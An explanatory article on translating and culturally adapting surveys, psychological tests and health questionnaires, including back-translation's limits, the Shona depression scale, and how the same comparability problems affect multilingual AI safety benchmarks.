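# Translation and cultural adaptation in surveys, tests and multilingual AI safety evaluation

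## Why a correct translation can still measure the wrong thing

Researchers who want to compare people in different countries usually write a questionnaire or test in one language and then produce versions in others. Survey methodologists and psychologists have been working since about 1970 on how to make the results from those versions comparable. Developers of safety tests for AI models came to the problem much later, when they began to check whether a model that behaves well in English also does so in languages such as Swahili or Bengali. Many of them start by translating English prompts.

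### Walking several blocks

The SF-36 is an American health survey of 36 questions. One of them lists everyday activities, such as "walking several blocks", and asks whether the respondent's health limits each one. The Sleep Heart Health Study's *Medical Outcomes Study SF-36* entry gives three possible answers: limited a lot, limited a little, or not limited at all.

Americans use a block as a rough unit of distance, and a faithful translation of the word can fail to convey that distance in another country. *Dutch translation and cross-cultural adaptation of the PROMIS physical function item bank* (Oude Voshaar, ten Klooster and colleagues, 2012) covers 124 American questions, including "Are you able to walk a block on flat ground?" The expert committee reasoned that a block would mean different distances to different Dutch people because Dutch streets follow no regular grid. Two patients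 with equally stiff knees might give different answers because one pictured 60 metres and the other 300. The committee replaced the block with 150 metres. When the researchers interviewed Dutch patients about the questions, five patients to each question, the new wording caused no trouble.

Teams elsewhere replaced blocks in other ways. The Persian version of an arthritis questionnaire asks about walking "several alleys", according to *Translation and validation study of the Persian version*. People in Malawi do not measure distance in blocks, so the translators working on *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric validation of the Chichewa (Malawi) PedsQL 4.0* (Ngwira, Maheswaran and colleagues, 2024) changed one block to three double classrooms, a length that schoolchildren could picture, but nobody tested this wording with the children. The second version of the SF-36 has no blocks even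 in English, where Optum's *Abbreviated Item Content for the SF-36v2 Health Survey Health Domain Scales* lists "Walking several hundred yards". *Cross-cultural comparisons of the content of SF-36 translations across 10 countries* found that items about physical activities uncommon outside the United States were among the hardest to translate.

### Translation, adaptation and comparability

Survey researchers call a questionnaire or test an instrument, and each question or task in it an item. The construct is what the instrument's makers want to measure, such as depression, reading skill or, in the walking example, physical functioning. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the answers. The wording of an item matters to them only as far as it affects how well the answers reflect the construct. The source version is the instrument in its original language, and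 a target version is a version for another language or culture.

Translation puts an item into another language while keeping its content. In *Overview*, a chapter of guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) expect a successful translation to keep the question's meaning and format, offer the same range of answers, and present respondents with the same stimulus.

Adaptation is a deliberate change to an item's content, format or references so that it works in another culture. Some AI papers call this transcreation or localization. The Dutch 150 metres is an adaptation, since the English sentence doesn't mention that distance. *Adaptation*, a companion chapter by Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), gives another example. Converting "Can you run 100 yards?" to metres produces "Can you run 91.4 metres?", which is accurate but an odd question. Researchers in Vietnam,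 worried that respondents could not picture the distance, kept the yards and added "or the distance of three light poles".

Translation and adaptation often overlap. A word-for-word Hebrew translation of "neither agree nor disagree" reads something like "no agree, no no agree", so Hebrew questionnaires of the International Social Survey Programme label that answer "in the middle". Translating the label therefore meant redesigning part of the answer scale.

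Equal scores on two versions of a questionnaire should mean the same thing, but it can be hard to tell whether an adaptation protects that comparability or damages it. The SF-36 asks about walking more than a mile. Wood Dauphinee, Gauthier and colleagues (1997), in *Readying a US measure of health status, the SF-36*, report that a panel of English-speaking Canadians changed the mile to a kilometre after considerable discussion, reasoning that the idea of being able to walk quite a long way stayed the same. Oude Voshaar and colleagues used 1.5 kilometres where an earlier Dutch translation had used one, because they wanted the item to measure the same thing in both countries. Either distance is acceptable as language, but a mile is about 1.6 kilometres, so someone who can walk no more than 1.2 kilometres would report a limitation on the American form and none on the Canadian one.

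The Dutch team replaced the American door knob with a latch because most Dutch doors have latches. It had doubts about this change too, because a knob may be harder for arthritic hands to turn than a latch is to push down. If so, the adapted item would make Dutch patients look healthier than equally impaired Americans. The researchers said that only data could show whether this was the case.

Comparability also comes in degrees, which *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) illustrates with temperature scales. At the lowest level, two versions measure the same construct but may not share a unit or a zero point. At the next, they share a unit but start from different zero points, as Celsius and Kelvin do. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales, so researchers can compare changes, or the gap between men and women, across countries. They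 cannot compare the scores themselves, because 20 degrees Celsius and 20 kelvins are very different temperatures. At the highest level, the versions share both the unit and the zero point, which is needed for any ranking of countries by average score. Statisticians study this comparability under the name measurement invariance.

### Three kinds of bias

Van de Vijver and Tanzer use "bias" for any case in which differences in scores do not correspond to differences in the construct. Their example is a test item that asks for the capital of Poland. If the researcher only wants to know how many pupils in each country can name Warsaw, the comparison is sound. If the item is meant to measure general knowledge of geography, it is biased, because pupils in central Europe are more likely to know the answer than Australian pupils who know just as much geography. Bias therefore depends on the comparison.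 The same instrument may work well for comparing Germans with Danes and badly for comparing Germans with Japanese, so no one can certify a version as unbiased for every comparison.

The usual classification, which van de Vijver set out with the psychologist Kwok Leung in 1997, distinguishes construct, method and item bias.

Construct bias arises when the concept being measured differs between groups. One example is filial piety, the conduct of a good son or daughter. In Chinese societies it includes readiness to support one's parents financially in their old age, which is marginal to the Western notion. A questionnaire based on the Western notion therefore omits part of what matters to Chinese respondents, even if it is translated flawlessly.

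Method bias comes from differences between the samples, or from the way people take or answer the instrument. In a 1971 experiment by Deregowski and Serpell, Scottish and Zambian children did equally well at sorting miniature models of animals and vehicles, but the Scottish children did better at sorting photographs of the same models. Someone who saw only the photograph scores might have concluded that the Scottish children were better at sorting. Method bias tends to shift every item in the same direction, so the result looks just like a real difference in averages. The answer sheet can also cause problems. Some Malawian children circled every box instead of choosing one, until an interviewer explained the instructions.

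Item bias occurs when people from different groups who are equal on the construct have different expected scores on a single item. For example, English anxiety questionnaires often ask about "butterflies in the stomach". Dutch has the same expression, word for word, but Dutch speakers often use it for falling in love, so a respondent who is happily in love can get a higher anxiety score.

A fluent translator working alone could notice some item bias. *Translating Tests*, a set of guidelines by van de Vijver and Ronald Hambleton, attributes much of it to poor translation, such as the wrong choice of word, and a Dutch translator would surely notice the problem with "butterflies in the stomach". Other biased items are easy to translate, and spotting the problem requires knowing something about the people who will answer them. One Western questionnaire on coping with stress asked whether people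 had "watched more television than usual", and researchers had to remove the item for people in the Sahel who had no electricity at home. In Malawi, Ngwira and colleagues used two experienced local translators and two back-translators, and the agreed version contained *kusamba*, the ordinary Chichewa word for bathing. The team learned only from interviews with young people that adolescent girls also connect the word with menstruation, and solved the problem by adding the word for "body".

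Translators can do little about construct bias and method bias. With construct bias, every sentence can be translated correctly while the questionnaire still lacks questions it needs. Finding the gap takes someone who knows how people in the target culture understand the construct. Method bias arises in the classroom or the interview, where the translator is usually absent. Mohler and colleagues warn that translators cannot be expected to understand every measurement factor in adapting a question, and may not know the everyday speech of the people who will answer it. They recommend a team with expertise in adaptation, measurement, and the languages and cultures involved.

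### How the field developed

The methods grew out of cross-cultural psychology. In 1970 Oswald Werner and Donald Campbell described back-translation, in which a second translator puts the translated text back into the source language for comparison with the original. They also proposed decentering, in which researchers remove culture-specific words from the source version as well. Health researchers later wrote their own procedures. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993) proposed standard guidelines and applied them to 17 existing adaptations, which were unevenly reported. The International Test Commission, an association of psychological societies and testing organisations, began work on general guidelines in the early 1990s. Its *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contain 18 guidelines, covering the work from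 preparation to documentation. By then large international studies had made such work routine. PISA, the OECD's test of fifteen-year-olds, first ran in 2000 and the European Social Survey in 2002. The European Social Survey uses teams rather than lone translators to produce its questionnaires, a procedure known as TRAPD, and Mohler and colleagues model their guidelines on it.

### The same problem in AI safety tests

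A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, with scoring rules, that tests whether an AI model responds safely. The prompts typically ask for help with something harmful, and the model complies, refuses, or does something in between. A human rater or a model judge (a second AI model with written scoring instructions) labels each response. The share of harmful requests that the model complies with is its unsafe-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. A model could get a perfect score on this measure by refusing everything, so some benchmarks also test for over-refusal by adding harmless requests and counting how many the model refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures both, using harmful and harmless prompts that share most of their wording. A multilingual benchmark repeats the procedure in each language. For example, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and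 Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) took an existing benchmark of 1,680 harmful questions, translated and verified them in a set of 12 languages, and scored the responses with judgement prompts from earlier work.

In survey terms, the benchmark is the instrument, each prompt is an item, the model is the respondent, and its safety is the construct. Even with the same model responding throughout, an unsafe-response rate of 20% may not mean the same in Thai as in English. Construct bias arises because what counts as harmful depends partly on local law and custom, and *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated benchmarks "inherit the harm structure of their English source". Method bias can arise if a model judge reads one language less well than another, and item bias if a single prompt loses its harmful meaning in translation. Suppose a model complies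 with 20 of 100 harmful prompts in English, and would comply with harmful prompts just as often in the target language. If 30 of the translated prompts have become harmless, only 70 can still draw an unsafe response, so the measured rate falls to 14% and the model looks safer although its behaviour is the same.

Benchmark developers have noticed this problem. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, told its translators to aim for cultural and contextual equivalence rather than word-for-word translation. They also had to preserve the intent, tone and "harm framing" of the English prompt, and to flag phrases they could not translate instead of softening them. Reviewers then checked a sample of 50 to 100 prompts in each language. A survey methodologist would see at least two jobs in those instructions, given to the same person. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource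 Languages* (2026) goes further and calls for evaluation methods "that go beyond translated benchmarks". Who should do this work and how to check it depend on whether making a safety test for another language is translation, adaptation or both, and on what expertise each requires.

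## Choosing whether to translate, adapt or write new items

Before hiring translators, a team has to decide whether people in every country should answer the same questions. A clinic in Zimbabwe that wants to screen patients for depression could translate a foreign questionnaire, change parts of it to suit Zimbabwean patients, or use questions written for those patients from the start.

### The same questions or different ones

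The simplest design to organise is to write one source questionnaire and translate it. Harkness, Bilgen and colleagues (2016), in *Questionnaire Design*, say its main advantage is that everyone gets the same stimulus, so researchers can compare countries question by question. It is also the only design available to researchers who want to repeat questions from earlier surveys. It works well when the thing a question refers to exists everywhere. The European Social Survey had no trouble translating a question about whether people belong to a religion or denomination, but the same approach failed for the question about walking several blocks. A close translation can also change a question's meaning. A French respondent who reads a close translation of "Does he like adventures?" will probably think of love affairs.

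A less visible drawback is that questions designed to work in every country tend to be less specific, as an appendix to the chapter, *Advantages and Constraints on Different Approaches to Question Design*, points out. A question about "religious services" works in more countries than one about Sunday Mass, but it tells a researcher less about Catholics. The shared questions may also cover the construct well in one country but only partly in another. The XL-SafetyBench paper objects to translated AI safety prompts for much the same reason.

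The alternative is to ask different questions about the same construct. To measure intelligence, for example, Harkness and colleagues suggest that the best question in one place might be whether a person is quick-witted, and in another whether she gives considered responses or knows whom to ask for help. Each national team picks the questions that are most meaningful to its own population, and a country that joins late can write its own instead of accepting a finished questionnaire. But researchers can't compare answers to individual questions, because the questions differ between countries. They have to assume that the different sets of questions measure the same construct, and if that assumption is wrong, the comparison is invalid. Harkness and colleagues found it difficult to name any survey that asks most of its substantive questions this way, so a team trying it would have little past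 experience to draw on.

Many international surveys combine translated and country-specific content, sometimes within one question. Respondents in every country are asked "What is the highest level of education you have completed?", but the answer options are national school types and qualifications, because a translated list of American diplomas would not fit the German school system. Researchers later convert the answers to an international standard.

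Researchers can create a same-question design without starting from one country's questionnaire. In Werner and Campbell's decentering, they write the questions in two languages at once, with neither version as the source, and remove whatever belongs to only one of the cultures. If American and Dutch researchers had decentered the walking item, the American version would have dropped the block too, and both versions might have asked about a five-minute walk. Harkness and colleagues consider the method suitable only for projects in two languages. It takes a great deal of work, and few people have described recent experience with it. It can also produce bland questions that matter little to people in both cultures, because researchers drop or alter everything that causes difficulty in either.

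### What the test guidelines require

The International Test Commission addresses this decision at the start of its guidelines. It uses "adaptation" more broadly than survey researchers do, to mean the whole process of moving a test to another language and culture, including deciding whether to move it at all. Translation is only one step in that process. The 18 guidelines include three on preconditions, five on development, four on statistical confirmation, and two each on administration, on scoring and interpretation, and on documentation.

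The guidelines are broad, so Hernández, Hidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *International Test Commission guidelines for test adaptation*, turned them into a checklist of 29 criteria, which they revised after comments from 12 experts. Before any work begins, the team must get permission from the test's owner, even if the test is only for research. It must also judge whether the construct and the content of the items overlap enough between the two populations for the intended use of the scores. Hernández and colleagues expect theoretical and empirical evidence that the construct is relevant to the target population, and a reason for adapting an existing test instead of writing a new one. A team planning to measure filial piety in China with a Western questionnaire ought to stop here, before paying a translator. The last precondition is to look for cultural and linguistic differences unrelated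 to the test's purpose and plan how to keep them from affecting the scores.

Some tests may fail these conditions however much a team changes them. Judd, Colon and colleagues (2023) note in *Neuropsychological Application of the International Test Commission's (ITC) Guidelines* that tests for brain disorders often rely on skills people learn at school. They cite a 2013 study by Nielsen and Jørgensen, in which illiterate Turkish immigrants in Denmark performed drawing tasks just as people with neurocognitive disorders do. Better Turkish instructions would not have helped, because the immigrants had never learned to draw in the way the tasks assume. Judd and colleagues suggest that developing new assessments of everyday functioning may be preferable for illiterate people.

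Once a team decides to go ahead, the first development guideline covers who should be on the team. According to the checklist, it needs professional translators who are proficient in both languages and know the cultures, along with experts in the construct, the cultures and test construction. One person may fill more than one of these roles, but a bilingual colleague with no other training doesn't qualify for any of them. At least two translators or teams then work independently, and a committee compares their versions and agrees on one. Under the other development guidelines, the team gathers evidence that the instructions and items mean much the same to everyone, and that the answer formats, rating scales and testing procedures suit each population. The team must also try the adapted test on a small sample while there is still time to change it.

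Few teams do all of this. Hernández and colleagues report that a 2016 Google Scholar search found more than 18,000 mentions of the guidelines. Yet Rios and Sireci (2014) found that most papers they reviewed that both adapted a test and compared cultures had not followed the recommendations. PISA, which the Commission presents as an example to others, is an exception.

### What prompts an adaptation

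Adaptations are made for different reasons, and the reason affects who is likely to notice that one is needed. The types that Mohler and colleagues list can be grouped roughly by whether the reason is culture, language, convention or familiarity.

Culture affects which content is acceptable or relevant. In one part of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, the child has to find what is missing from a picture. Where the original shows a person missing a body part, the Japanese version shows an object missing a part. Researchers may also add content, such as local symptoms of a disease, so that a questionnaire covers the illness as patients there experience it.

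A question may have to change because of the language even when its content is culturally acceptable. Korean speakers choose their forms of address by age, social status and relationship. An interviewer in Seoul may therefore need several versions of a question that an American interviewer reads to everyone in the same words.

Conventions include units of measurement, laws and institutions. A question about the head of government is easily adapted to name the prime minister in Britain and the president in the United States. Amounts of money are harder to convert because exchange rates ignore differences in purchasing power, so some questionnaires refer to each country's median wage instead. It is less clear what to do about a question on the minimum wage in a country that has none.

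Familiarity concerns how well respondents know the form of the task. Many questionnaires ask respondents to mark their position on a picture of a ladder or thermometer, which helps only those who know how to read it. People who have never rated anything on a scale may need a fuller explanation before they can give meaningful answers.

A single item can raise several of these problems. One international project proposed to ask "Can you lift a two-liter bottle of water or soda". Teams in several countries objected that their usual bottle held 1.5 litres, that people there did not use "soda" as a category, and that they couldn't tell whether the bottle was glass or plastic. They also had to write "full bottle" in their translations, because the English only implied it. Some worried that so much detail would change how respondents pictured the task. A good translator would probably have noticed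 the missing "full". Choosing the bottle's size, however, is a measurement decision, because a 1.5-litre bottle is half a kilogram lighter and so makes the item easier. Mohler and colleagues warn that an item sometimes needs so many changes that the team should discard it.

### Depression scales in Zimbabwe

Researchers in Zimbabwe have used both imported depression questionnaires and a local one, so we can see what is gained by writing items locally. Shona, the country's main language, has no direct equivalent of the word "depression". Patel, Abas and colleagues (2001) report in *Depression in developing countries* that patients usually come to the clinic with physical complaints such as headaches and fatigue. Most depressed patients attribute their symptoms to *kufungisisa* ("thinking too much"), supernatural causes or social stress, but most readily describe emotional symptoms when a doctor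 asks. Something close to the Western construct therefore seems to exist in Zimbabwe, though people there describe and explain it differently.

In the 1980s researchers in Zimbabwe used the World Health Organization (WHO) Self-Reporting Questionnaire, which usually asks 20 yes-or-no questions. A panel of experts had developed it for developing countries, drawing partly on an interview that British clinicians used. The psychiatrist Vikram Patel and colleagues then built an instrument in Shona, which they describe in *The Shona Symptom Questionnaire* (1997). They held focus groups and interviews to collect the expressions people used for mental distress, then added items from the WHO questionnaire, for a total of 56 trial items.

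The researchers gave the trial items to 302 randomly selected patients in Harare, some at primary care clinics and some at traditional healers' practices. Each patient had a standard psychiatric interview, and the researchers asked the nurse or healer for a diagnosis (*Etic and emic criteria for non-psychotic mental disorder*, 1997). They counted a patient as a case only if both the interview and the nurse or healer's diagnosis identified a mental disorder, and 100 patients met this criterion. They then used discriminant analysis, a statistical method, to find the items that best separated cases from other patients, and kept 14.

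Haney, Singh and colleagues (2014) report in *One size does not fit all* that nine of the 14 Shona items overlap with the WHO questionnaire. The other five ask about bad dreams, thinking deeply or about many things, seeing or hearing things that others cannot, failing to concentrate, and losing one's temper over trivial matters. The overlapping items differ somewhat in wording. For example, the WHO item asks whether people cry more than usual, while the Shona item asks whether life was ever so tough that they cried or wanted to.

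A clinic that screens patients with the questionnaire counts the "yes" answers and refers everyone who reaches a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of true cases who reach the cut-off, and specificity is the share of other patients who stay below it. With a cut-off of eight, sensitivity was 67% and specificity 83%, so the questionnaire missed 33 of the 100 cases and wrongly picked out about 34 of the other 202 patients. With a cut-off of six, sensitivity rises to 82% and specificity falls to 70%, according to FPR's database entry *The Shona Symptom Questionnaire*. Answers to the 14 items were also consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. The questionnaire would probably perform slightly worse on new patients, because the team chose the items and tested them on the same people.

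The Shona questionnaire does not clearly outperform the imported ones, which suggests that local wording does not make a large difference. Patel and colleagues report that it and the WHO questionnaire classified more than 80% of primary care patients the same way. In *Validation of screening tools for depression and anxiety disorders*, Chibanda, Verhey and colleagues (2016) gave the Shona questionnaire and the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression scale used worldwide, to 264 patients at a Harare clinic, whom psychiatrists then interviewed. At their best cut-offs, the Shona questionnaire had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 73%, and the PHQ-9 had 85% and 69%, differences well within the margin of error. The tasks differed slightly, since the researchers judged the Shona questionnaire on finding depression or anxiety and the PHQ-9 on finding depression alone.

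One study appears to favour the translated WHO questionnaire over the Shona one, but no psychiatrist examined its participants. Haney and colleagues took the WHO result as the truth, so any disagreement counted as an error in the Shona questionnaire. In their survey data from 4,795 people aged 15 to 24 in Manicaland province, 8.6% reached the cut-off of eight on the WHO questionnaire and only 4.4% reached eight on the Shona one. They recommended lowering the Shona cut-off to five or staying with the WHO questionnaire. Interviewers had asked the nine overlapping questions only once, in the WHO's wording, which removed much of what was local about the Shona version. The shared cut-off was also stricter for the Shona questionnaire, which has 14 questions to the WHO's 20. With a Shona cut-off of six, 8.9% of the teenagers and 11.0% of those in their early twenties reached it, close to the WHO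 questionnaire's 8.1% and 9.3%. With the recommended cut-off of five, the figures rise to 13.2% and 16.2%, well above the WHO results.

Patel and colleagues concluded that methods from one culture can identify depression in another, provided that the concepts are translated correctly. This finding supports translation, but establishing it required local research. Before the interviews in Harare, nobody could have known that most of the symptoms that best identified cases were already on the WHO's list. The result also would not carry over to a construct such as filial piety.

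### What adaptation costs

A change that improves an instrument in one country can spoil the comparison with others. When the aim is to compare countries, Behr and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement Instruments in Cross National Surveys*, consider the same errors everywhere less of a problem than small errors in one country and large ones in another. This can mean asking a mediocre question in every country and not letting individual teams improve it. Suppose that 20% of people in one country and 25% in another have back pain, and that a vague question adds five percentage points to both figures. The survey results would be 25% and 30%, which are both too high but still show the correct gap. If only the second country fixes its question, both results will be 25% and the gap will disappear.

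This argument holds only if the flaw has the same effect everywhere. The item about several blocks confuses Dutch respondents but not American ones, so keeping it unchanged would also damage the comparison.

Large surveys therefore allow adaptation but restrict it. In a project that asks the same questions everywhere, Mohler and colleagues would allow substantive changes only when they are needed to keep measurement comparable or to protect the team from some other serious harm. They want the project to decide in advance who approves changes, and to tell the other countries about each proposal so that those countries can comment or make the same change. It also helps to plan for some changes in the source questionnaire, for example by leaving a gap for each country's nationality in a question about national pride.

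They also want teams to publish every change and the reason for it. Harkness and colleagues describe an analysis of five surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States. Translators had translated the answer "fair" inconsistently in a question about respondents' own health, and this alone produced different patterns of answers. Without a record of the wording, an analyst could easily have mistaken this for a difference in health.

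Another option is to leave a question as it is and measure how people in each country use the answer scale. With anchoring vignettes, respondents rate themselves and several imaginary people, such as a man who gets out of breath after one flight of stairs. If Swedes rate that man's health as poor and Chinese respondents rate it as fair, researchers can adjust the self-ratings to account for the difference. The adjustment assumes that everyone understands the descriptions the same way and rates the imaginary people by the standard they apply to themselves. Either assumption may be wrong.

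### A shared core with local items

Researchers who want both comparability and local detail can ask everyone the same core questions and let each country add its own. The WHO's quality-of-life questionnaires are structured this way. Researchers compare countries on the core questions and use the added ones to describe each population more fully.

The Manicaland survey used a similar design. Its interviewers asked the WHO's 20 questions and the five found only in the Shona questionnaire, and the researchers calculated both scores from one interview. This avoided a second interview, but the shared questions could have only one wording, and the survey used the WHO's. Scores on a shared core remain comparable only if local teams don't change it.

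Local items also can't correct bias in the core items. A Chinese team could add its own questions to a Western core on filial piety, but the comparison with Western countries would still be based on the Western notion of filial piety.

### Letting the purpose decide

The best design depends on how researchers want to use the scores. Those who want to rank countries by their rate of depression need the same items everywhere, with as few local changes as possible. A clinic in Harare that wants to identify its depressed patients needs a questionnaire that works there, and can change the items freely as long as it tests the result. The International Test Commission assumed in the first edition of its guidelines that people adapt tests to compare groups. In the second edition, which Judd and colleagues reprint in part, the Commission recognises other purposes, such as testing pupils from different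 ethnic groups who have not all mastered the language of the test.

Some studies have both purposes. *Church-based problem-solving therapy for adolescent girls and young women*, the protocol for a trial in Zambia, concerns participants with a history of gender-based violence. The researchers want to know whether the therapy relieves distress in the form it takes in southern Africa, and they also want results that doctors elsewhere will recognise. They use the Shona questionnaire for the primary outcome because it was developed for patients in that region, and the PHQ-9 for a secondary outcome because it is known worldwide and clinics in Zambia already use it.

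Here the rule has to apply to each comparison separately. The trial mainly compares participants who receive the therapy with those who don't. Both groups come from the same population, so a local instrument is enough. Comparing the results with those of trials on other continents requires a common instrument, and the PHQ-9 is the obvious candidate. However, its wide use doesn't show that a score of 11 means the same in Lusaka as in London. The PHQ-9 also affects who can join the trial, which admits only people who score between 10 and 14. A young woman whose distress shows mainly in symptoms that the PHQ-9 omits might be excluded before the Shona questionnaire could record them.

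A questionnaire developed for one population still needs testing before it is used with another, even if both are in Africa. In *Validation of Shona Symptom Questionnaire (SSQ-14), Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)*, Ceccolini, Dambi and colleagues (2025) tested the SSQ-14 alongside the PHQ-9 in Zanzibar rather than assuming it would be suitable there.

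## Back-translation and what it fails to catch

The person in charge of a translated questionnaire often can't read it. An American psychologist who orders a version in Chamorro, the indigenous language of Guam, may not know the language. In back-translation, a second translator turns the Chamorro back into English so that she can compare the result with her original. Health researchers in particular rely on this method. In *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, a doctoral thesis that is very critical of the method, Coulthard (2013) counted 1,765 articles on Google Scholar citing the paper that made it popular.

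### Brislin's procedure

The psychologist Richard Brislin tested the method in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970). He worked at the University of Guam with 94 students who spoke English and another language, usually one from the Pacific islands.

In Coulthard's account of the procedure, the researcher first writes the English text in simple sentences, repeating nouns instead of using pronouns and avoiding metaphors, because such English is easier to translate. One bilingual person translates the text, and another, who has not seen the original, translates it back into English. Raters then compare the two English texts and mark every difference that could change the meaning, such as "hunger" where the original had "food". The raters need to know only English, although Brislin also suggested having bilingual raters compare the original with the translation itself.

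When the raters find an error, the researcher asks both translators where it came from. Either translator may have made a mistake, or the English may contain a phrase with no good equivalent, in which case the researcher rewrites the English. The cycle repeats until the raters find no errors. The researcher then tries the translation on speakers of the target language and asks a bilingual person to read it critically. Finally, bilingual people answer the questionnaire in either language or a mixture of both, so the researcher can check whether the versions produce similar scores.

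Brislin did most of this with a 33-item scale that measures how far people describe themselves in flattering terms. Producing the Chamorro version took six translators, three rounds and more than 200 hours, and removed about 50 errors. A trial with students then led to further changes that comparing the English texts had not prompted. In the final test, students who answered in English averaged 14.45 and those who answered in Chamorro averaged 14.20. The translation seems to have worked, although groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest difference.

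Researchers who cite Brislin today often do much less than he described. Many are translating a published questionnaire whose English they can't change. Coulthard adds that the 1970 paper describes four versions of the method, so readers can't tell what a team did from the phrase "according to Brislin (1970)".

### What a matching text proves

Back-translation is attractive because it lets a coordinator with 20 language versions to approve check them all in the same way, in English, without knowing any of the languages. Coulthard criticizes this as "monolingual control of a multilingual process", but the coordinator may have no colleague who reads Latvian, for example.

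Two matching English texts don't prove that the translation between them is good, and Brislin gave three reasons. Both translators may habitually treat two words as equivalent when they don't quite correspond, such as "friend" and the Spanish *amigo*. The back-translator may work out what a clumsy sentence was meant to say and write good English. Or the first translator may have kept the English grammar, which makes the text easy to turn back into English but useless to people who speak only the target language. In *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, Steve Dept, a co-founder of the translation firm cApStAn, remarks that people often forget Brislin also described the method's shortcomings.

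Back-translation can miss a bad translation, as the question "Are you able to walk a block on flat ground?" shows. Suppose a Dutch translator writes *blok* for "block". The back-translator returns "Can you walk a block on level ground?" and the American reviewer approves it. Dutch patients won't know how far the question means, but the reviewer can't see this because "a block" is clear to an American.

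If the translator instead writes 150 metres, as the Dutch committee did, the question comes back as "Can you walk 150 metres on level ground?" A reviewer who doesn't know why the block was replaced with a distance will mark the change as an error and may ask the Dutch team to put the block back. Back-translation therefore misses a real problem in the literal version and wrongly flags the better one.

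Back-translation can also miss changes in the difficulty of a knowledge test. Asking how many sides a hexagon has tests vocabulary in English, but the German word for hexagon, *Sechseck*, literally means "six-corner" and almost gives the answer. Back-translation wouldn't reveal the problem because the result would match the original English exactly.

Back-translation therefore favours literal wording. A literal sentence usually passes without comment, while an adaptation creates a difference that the translator has to justify to someone who can't read the language. A translator who knows this has a reason to stay close to the English. In *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, Walde and Völlm (2023) list this bias towards the source text among back-translation's shortcomings and warn that it hinders necessary cultural adaptations.

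Changing the back-translator's instructions mostly trades one kind of error for another, because a readable back-translation can hide awkward phrasing, while a very literal one makes ordinary differences between two languages look like mistakes. In *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, Behr and Hanke (2019) wanted the back-translators in a planned experiment to document the text without improving it, so that clumsy wording would show. *A checklist for translating and adapting questionnaires (CTAQ) in healthcare research*, which a panel of experts agreed on, favors a flexible and readable translation over a word-for-word one.

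### The European Quality of Life Survey

The best-documented test of back-translation in a large survey uses the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey, which the EU agency Eurofound runs to compare living conditions across countries. GfK EU3C's *3rd European Quality of Life Survey Translation report* describes how the company organised the work. Two translators for each language worked separately, and a national project manager reviewed their drafts. A translation agency then translated the new and modified questions back into English, using a spreadsheet that hid and locked the original English. GfK EU3C compared the two English texts and raised any differences with the national managers. For many languages, a native speaker who had not worked on the translation also checked it.

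In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Dorothée Behr (2017) used a record of the problems that an official back-translation step had flagged. She had additional people compare the same back-translations with the original English, and they were inconsistent in the problems they detected. She also had native speakers check the translations themselves, and compared their findings with those of the official step. Back-translation had uncovered some problems, but it had also caused "quite a number of false alarms" and missed many other problems. Behr considers the missed problems the more important failing.

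The German version has examples of each outcome. Behr and Hanke give three of the examples below, and Walde and Völlm quote the one about care services.

| English original | Back-translation | Result of comparing the English texts | The German wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "campaigning", as an activity of charities | "election campaigning" | Correct alarm | *Wahlkampf* refers only to elections |
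| "downhearted and depressed" | "low and depressed" | Missed problem | *depressiv* suggests the illness more than a low mood |
| "care services", including child care | "care services" | Missed problem | *Pflegedienste* serve only ill or elderly people |
| "a club, society or an association" | "an association, a collective or a federation" | False alarm | Acceptable |

The two missed problems have the same cause. In English, "depressed" can describe a mood or an illness, and "care" can mean looking after toddlers or frail pensioners. German has different words for these meanings, and the translator chose badly between them. Translating back into English removed the distinction, which hid the error. A reviewer comparing English texts tends to miss any mistake that depends on a distinction English doesn't make.

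Brislin's results suggest how much reviewers can differ. Two raters, one of them Brislin himself, marked errors in 90 back-translated essays. They largely agreed on which essays had many errors, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.93 depending on the set of essays, but agreed much less on what the errors were. Whichever rater found fewer errors marked only 51% to 64% of those the other found. That level of agreement may be enough for choosing a translator, but someone correcting a questionnaire needs to know which items are wrong.

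Schoua-Glusberg and Villar (2013), in *Backtranslation vs. Committee Approach*, counted the false alarms that back-translation raised about a Polish version of a 66-item questionnaire on coping with stress. The back-translation of 31 items appeared fully consistent with the English. The researchers investigated the other 35 with another Polish translator. The Polish was at fault in 12 of them, and the back-translator had introduced the problem in another 12. Five were not really problems, and six remained unresolved because of idioms or ambiguities in the English. About half of the alarms were therefore false. A committee of translators also found ten places where the Polish sounded stilted although the back-translation had shown no problem. Another pair of translators might have produced different proportions, but someone who read only English could not have told the 12 real faults from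 the other 23 differences.

### What the method does well

Back-translation did catch the error that made charities seem to be running for office. It is also likely to catch a missing "not", a skipped question or a sentence that the translator completely misunderstood. Coulthard argues that it detects poor command of a language but doesn't measure the quality of a translation. Brislin's data fit this argument. His Palauan translators' work contained more errors than his Chamorro translators' work, and only four of the 20 Palauan translators had completed two semesters of English composition with at least a C, compared with 13 of the 20 Chamorro translators.

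Finding incompetence is useful to a client who doesn't know how competent the translators are. Coulthard's trials illustrate this, although he concludes that researchers need expert translators, not back-translation. In the first trial, two expert translators worked on a questionnaire, and a back-translation of an early draft revealed nothing they hadn't already discussed. In the second, the translation was unacceptable because one translator was "either not expert or not professional". Coulthard could judge that translation because he knew both languages, but many clients don't.

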